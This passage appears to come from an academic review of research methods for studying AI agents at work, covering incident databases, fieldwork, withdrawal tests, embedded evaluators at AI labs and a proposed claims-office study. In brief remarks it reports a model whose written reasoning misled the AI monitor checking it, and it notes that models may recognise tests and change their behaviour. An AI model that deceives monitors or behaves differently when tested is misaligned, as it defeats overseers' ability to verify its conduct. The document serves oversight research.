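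*A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2025) defines control as a worker's own sense of being in charge. It describes four ways workers try to protect that sense, depending on whether their workplace encourages or limits delegation to AI and whether they like that policy. The model includes workers who want to delegate but are not allowed to, a group that earlier theories of adaptation had overlooked. It is useful for understanding stress and job satisfaction, but an employee who reads an agent's confident reports may feel in control without being able to stop the agent.

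*When Talk and Walk Diverge* (Ghasemaghaei, 2026) uses the word "misalignment" in another sense, for an AI recommendation that contradicts the company's stated policy. In an experiment, 349 employees considered a hiring decision. Those who saw such a contradiction were more likely to feel that the company had broken its word, and as a result they trusted and relied on the AI less. That reaction is healthy, but it depends on people being able to see the contradiction. In the Mythos 5 incident, the failure was hard to detect, even with a monitor that had access to everything the model wrote.

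Researchers have mostly judged delegation by how well the work gets done. *Prescribing Partnership*, a 2026 paper, divides work between people and AI based on the AI's uncertainty and how critical the task is. When its system assigned codes to medical records, accuracy on a combined measure of missed and wrong codes rose from 0.74 to 0.82, and effort fell by 45%. But a system that uses the AI's uncertainty to decide when a person should step in would not have caught Opus 4.7, which almost never questioned its assumption that the company was part of the exercise.

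Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, come closest to addressing failures that arise from the AI system itself. Working in business schools, they ask which theories of teamwork still hold when one team member is an AI agent. They distinguish uncertainty about what the agent will do next, whether its output is well founded, and whether it will keep the same goals and limits after an update or a change in its instructions. Theories of teamwork assume that members who keep comparing notes will come to understand each other better. Lou and colleagues argue that when one member is an agent, this process may widen the differences instead, and that people may share the agent's picture of the situation while losing the ability to oversee the agent.

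They present this as an argument and a research agenda, without data of their own. A company could test part of it by giving an agent a task it cannot finish within its limits, asking the supervisor at intervals what the agent is doing, and comparing the answers with a record the agent cannot edit.

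## Research methods that remain useful for AI in use

To find out whether a supervisor still understands an AI agent, a researcher has to compare what the supervisor believes with what the agent did. Information systems researchers have established methods for studying beliefs, habits and organisations. They have less practice studying how systems behave, because ordinary software usually did the same thing every time. Most of their methods still work for AI, but several need a second source of evidence.

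### Whose intentions count

A study of unintended consequences has to establish whose intentions it means. Benbya and colleagues propose about 20 guiding questions, of which four are central: unintended by whom, in relation to what, for whom, and when. For example, if an insurer introduces an AI agent that asks claimants for documents, and some people with valid claims give up, a study would have to ask who did not intend that result.

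| Question | In this example |
|---|---|
| Unintended by whom? | The claims manager may regret the lost claims, while whoever set a target for lower payouts may not mind |
| In relation to what? | The cause may be the agent, one of its instructions, or a cut in phone staff made at the same time |
| Unintended for whom? | The insurer saves money, the claimants lose it, and the remaining clerks take the angry calls |
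| When? | Faster decisions show up within a week, abandoned claims perhaps only after months |

They also ask separately whether anyone intended the outcome and whether anyone anticipated it. These questions are most useful if a team answers them in writing before the system starts, because afterwards people can find an answer to fit almost any outcome.

All four questions concern people's intentions. For an AI agent, a researcher should also ask what its training and instructions rewarded, since the agent may have worked towards something none of these people wanted. Benbya and colleagues expect that AI may require additional questions.

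### Building a case from public documents

The researchers who studied Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts, used 114 public documents with 684 pages in all. These included two official inquiries, submissions to the inquiries, news reports, the department's replies to its critics and accounts by people who had received debt letters. The researchers worked in stages:

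1. They read the documents without a list of themes in mind, and wrote a timeline and a narrative of events.
2. Two research assistants labelled passages with short descriptions, called codes. One of the researchers labelled part of the material separately for comparison, and the team discussed the differences until it agreed on 129 codes.
3. They grouped the codes into 12 broader themes, now with the help of existing theories about the limits of organisations.
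4. They combined the themes into six dimensions and checked these against the documents.
5. They arranged the events in four phases and worked out how the dimensions influenced one another in each phase.

For example, the Ombudsman had noted that the scheme's risk plan covered only a shortage of resources. This observation supported a theme about the drive to save money, which became part of the dimension "limited vision".

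Anyone can repeat such a study, even if the institution refuses access. The method is good at establishing the order of events and what different groups said at the time. But agreement between coders only means that they read the passages the same way, and does not prove that one event caused another. The documents also exist largely because the scheme became a scandal. A system that harms people without attracting public attention leads to no Senate inquiry, so such cases cannot show how common the harm is.

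The public record can also change. The Royal Commission reported almost two years after the paper, and its findings weakened the "limited vision" explanation.

The main gap for AI is technical, because no description of a learned model is enough to work out what decision it would have produced in a particular case.

### Drawing causal loops

A causal loop diagram joins variables with arrows, each marked to show whether the two variables move in the same direction or in opposite directions. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a loop. *Reinforcing* loops amplify a change, and *balancing* loops counteract it. In an example from management theory, a tired person drinks coffee. This relieves the tiredness (a balancing loop) but makes it easier to put off sleep, so the person later needs more coffee (a reinforcing loop).

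Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used this method to study AccComp, an accounting firm whose staff lost a skill that software had taken over. After coding their interviews, they held workshops in which every member of the team drew possible networks of causes and effects. They then returned to the interviews, often trying to disprove their own ideas. Finally, they presented the resulting model to professional accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work.

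Asking practitioners to check a causal model can expose one that makes no sense to them. It cannot establish that the model has the direction of cause and effect right, because practitioners may find a wrong explanation just as plausible.

The diagram also contains no numbers. Suppose people start to rely slightly more on a system, and one trip round a reinforcing loop adds a further increase *g* times as large as the last. If *g* is less than 1, then:

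total increase = first increase × 1 / (1 − *g*)

With *g* = 0.5, reliance levels off at twice the first increase, and with *g* = 0.9 at ten times. If *g* is 1 or more, reliance keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. The same diagram fits all three cases, so a manager cannot tell from it whether occasional use of AI will end in complete dependence. The method began as a way to build mathematical simulations, but information systems researchers have mostly used it without the mathematics. Software that records how often people correct an AI model's drafts could now supply some of the numbers these simulations need.

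### Taking the system away

AccComp's accountants did not discover what they could no longer do until managers had withdrawn the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues doubt that a survey could easily have found the problem, because nobody can observe a skill directly and its loss often goes unnoticed. Many firms would also be reluctant to let outsiders see that their staff had become less competent.

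Researchers can turn this accident into a method by deliberately withdrawing a system briefly and recording which tasks go wrong and what people ask for. This can reveal functions that nobody knew the system performed, as happened at AccComp.

People may perform poorly after software is withdrawn because they have lost a skill, never had it, or now have too much to do. Testing them before the software is introduced shows whether they had the skill to begin with, and testing them with plenty of time shows whether overload is the problem. The researchers who studied AccComp could do neither because they arrived after the withdrawal.

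Deliberately withdrawing a system can also hurt people, so researchers in a hospital should use past or simulated cases instead of patients who need treatment that day. Outages and retired AI models provide unplanned withdrawals, but these are informative only if someone has already measured what people could do without the system.

### Fieldwork inside organisations

Fieldwork means spending weeks or months where people work, watching them, interviewing them and reading the records they produce. The AccComp study relied on interviews conducted in four overlapping rounds between November 2016 and September 2020. After the problem came up by chance in the first round, the researchers interviewed managers at the software's supplier to learn what the program had done. They then returned to AccComp with narrower questions, and in the last round they asked about inconsistencies in what people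 had told them. They didn't use the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee used it first, to avoid suggesting an answer.

Observation can reveal things that interviews miss. The researchers in the telecommunications company's sales unit could compare the sales calls recorded in the computer with the calls employees had actually made. Few employees would have reported the difference on a stranger's questionnaire. Fieldwork is probably the best of these methods for finding a problem that nobody thought to ask about, but studying one office cannot show how common the problem is. People may also behave differently when somebody is watching.

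An AI agent is harder to observe than a salesperson. It may do most of its work overnight, and a fieldworker in the office sees only the messages it sends. The fieldworker therefore also needs a record of its actions.

### Survey scales

A *validated scale* is a set of survey statements that researchers have tested. They write many statements about one kind of strain, try them on a first group of people, and drop those that don't fit with the rest or that overlap with another kind of strain. They then give the remaining statements to new people and check whether the scores are related to other measures as the theory predicts. Only the person under strain can report it, and a validated scale lets researchers compare reports from thousands of people. But a scale tested on email users may not work for users of AI agents, so researchers have to test it again.

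The greater weakness is that the same person often reports both the cause and the effect at the same time. Suppose stress is unrelated to performance, but a bad mood makes people report more stress and worse performance. If mood accounts for 20% of the variation in each set of answers, reported stress and performance will have a correlation of −0.20, slightly stronger than the −0.17 in the 2015 survey of salespeople. Mood may not have produced that result, but researchers cannot rule it out with a single survey.

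A better study would compare workers' self-reported stress in January with company records of their performance in March. This would largely remove the effect of a passing mood. It still would not prove that stress caused poor performance, because a difficult group of customers could cause both.

### Incident reports and their missing denominators

Incident databases collect cases from more organisations than any fieldworker could. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection that then held more than 1,500 incidents and issues compiled from an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal and other reports. More than 25 volunteers helped develop a classification with nine main categories and 69 subcategories. They tested it by classifying the same cases separately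 and revising definitions where they disagreed.

Such a collection shows what kinds of harm occur, but not how often. Suppose one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents in 100 million conversations, and another has 10 in one million. The first has four times as many incidents, but the second has 25 times the rate (10 per million against 0.4). Calculating the rate requires the number of conversations, which usually only the company knows. Hospitals are easier to compare because they know how many patients they treated as well as how many died.

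Incident counts are unreliable too. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that without legal requirements, companies have little incentive to report problems that could damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. Another collection, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers to find and enter cases. A rise in its total could reflect more harm, more journalists writing about AI, or more volunteers.

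Incident collections can still help people anticipate harms. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses a language model to find and summarise harmful consequences of technology in online articles. Nine computer science researchers first listed the consequences they could think of or find with an online search, then used the system to add an average of seven more. The study was small, and nobody checked which consequences later occurred, so the longer lists are not necessarily better forecasts.

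Literature reviews have a similar limitation. *Side Effects of AI Use* (Omura and dos Santos, 2026) sorts the side effects described in recent studies into 15 dimensions. A company could use these dimensions as a checklist, but the number of studies that mention a side effect depends on what researchers choose to study.

### Research that arrives after the system has changed

Robodebt began in July 2016, and the government suspended its main functions in November 2019. The researchers' paper appeared in September 2021, more than five years after the start and almost two years after the suspension. The fuller AccComp study took longer. The team began interviews in November 2016 and submitted the article in August 2021, and the journal published it in September 2023 after three revisions. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the article's submission and its publication.

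AI models change much faster. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluation group's reports on new models, with their dates. In 2025 METR published reports on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 and o4-mini (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November), on average 88 days apart. This interval is only a rough guide, because the list gives report dates rather than release dates and does not cover every model. At that pace, OpenAI would have released new models about 20 times between the start of Robodebt and the paper about it.

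The delay matters more for some findings than for others. The explanation of why a department ignored complaints does not depend on which software it used and was still useful in 2021. A measurement of how often a model invents facts may be out of date within months. Researchers can therefore take their time studying institutions, but they need to publish measurements of models quickly and state exactly which model they tested.

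Journals can publish faster. Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 earlier reviews and research agendas in *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, which went online 74 days after submission. They conclude that generative AI is developing faster than organisations and rules can adapt, and they want the field to help shape the technology instead of only analysing its effects. But a review of reviews relies on older studies, which may cover models that few people still use.

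### What has to be added

Four additions would make the older methods much more useful for AI. The most basic is a log of what an agent read, what it did and who approved it. The agent must not be able to edit this log. Researchers should also record the agent's actions separately from its explanations, since Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the AI monitor Anthropic used to check it.

Researchers also need a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions. Suppose errors in an office fall by half in March. Without this record, researchers cannot tell whether the clerks learned to use the agent better or the supplier replaced the model.

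The third addition is controlled testing of the model. A researcher can give it the same task many times and change one detail, as Vaid did in the experiments on cheating. A single run is weak evidence because the model may act differently the next time. If a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harm is about 3/*n*. After 300 such runs, the true rate could still be 1%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, researchers also have to compare the results with logs from real work.

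The last addition is privacy-preserving analysis of real use. For example, a provider could have software sort conversations by topic and release only totals for groups of at least 50 users. Those totals would supply some of the denominators missing from incident databases. But the minimum group size would also hide rare harms, and a conversation doesn't show what the user did afterwards, so researchers would still have to interview some of these users, with their consent.

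### Outside evaluators in AI companies

Most of these records belong to companies, and until recently few outsiders could see them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions.

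An assessment that began before this announcement shows what such access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on staffing, computing power and AI use. They were assessing how much AI speeds up the company's research, not studying harm, but interviews combined with internal records are close to what a fieldworker would want. METR published its findings on 5 November, a week after the visit ended.

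Readers could not check much of the evidence, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

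OpenAI followed with a pilot, and in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, it names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its own agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, read the models' raw written reasoning and review selected safety tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

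Transluce writes that this is not comparable to an employee's access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the limits on its work.

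Information systems researchers would recognise the argument for such access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. An evaluator who receives only the finished model cannot see whether employees ignored a warning during its development. Researchers trained in fieldwork could help, for instance by tracing a warning from the employee who raised it to the manager who dealt with it.

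To study AI in ordinary use, researchers would need access to the organisations where the exhausted clerk and the rejected claimant are found, as well as to an AI developer. Those organisations would have to agree to similar terms. The right to publish without a veto would be especially important there, because a company that controls both access and publication can keep its failures out of the record.

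### A study of an AI agent in a claims office

Suppose an insurer plans to introduce an AI agent in its 12 claims teams, which have ten clerks each. The agent will read claims, request missing documents and propose decisions. It may pay small claims by itself, but only a clerk may reject one. Researchers randomly divide the teams into three groups of four, and each group starts using the agent at a different time.

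| Group | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no agent | agent | agent | agent |
| B | no agent | no agent | agent | agent |
| C | no agent | no agent | no agent | agent |

For the first nine months, at least one group works without the agent, so a storm that brings in thousands of difficult claims affects both sides of the comparison. The staggered start also helps researchers separate the effect of a new model from the effect of clerks' experience, because all teams using the agent get a new version on the same day, but their experience depends on when they began. The researchers record each model change and run the old and new versions several times on the same 500 closed claims.

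Before the first team starts, the insurer and the researchers write down which harms they expect, for whom, and what would make them stop. Somebody outside the claims department has the authority to suspend the agent. The researchers then measure more than speed:

| Question | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Are the decisions right? | wrong decisions in a random sample of claims | specialists who are not told whether the agent was involved |
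| Do clerks still check? | share of planted errors they catch | false proposals that researchers cancel before they take effect |
| Does the work cause strain? | stress, including stress from checking | repeated surveys, compared with recorded working hours |
| Does the agent stay within its authority? | unauthorised actions per 1,000 claims | a log that the agent cannot edit |
| What does it cost claimants? | waiting time, document requests and abandoned claims | the insurer's records and interviews |

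The sample of decisions has to be large. With 1,000 claims from teams with the agent and 1,000 from teams without it, the study would have nearly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 5% to 8%. This assumes that the claims are independent, but claims handled by one team share a supervisor and local habits, so the real study would need more claims, and preferably more teams.

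Meanwhile, the researchers test a copy of the agent on simulated claims that it cannot settle within its authority, to see whether it stops and asks. One of them also spends two days a week in the office, alternating between teams with and without the agent. There, the researcher might discover, for instance, that clerks approve proposals unread on Friday afternoons, or that another department has started to do the checking.

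The planned withdrawal comes at the end of month 9, when group A has used the agent for six months, group B for three and group C not at all. All the clerks spend a day working on closed claims without the agent, so the test doesn't delay any claimant's payment. The researchers compare the results with a similar test from month 1. If group A has become worse and group C has not, the agent is the most likely cause. A second day of practice shows how quickly the skill returns.

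The researchers publish dated results every three months and explain the causes, which takes longer, in a later article. The insurer may ask them to remove customers' data and trade secrets, but they can state what they removed and whether the removal affected their conclusions.

They also interview about 40 claimants, including some whose claims the insurer paid, some whose claims it rejected and some who gave up. An interviewer from outside the insurer asks what they had to prove, whether they could reach a person and whether they understood the decision, and assures them that their answers will not affect their claim. The people who gave up are the hardest to recruit because they have stopped answering the insurer's letters. Usually only they can explain why they stopped, since the insurer's records just show the date.
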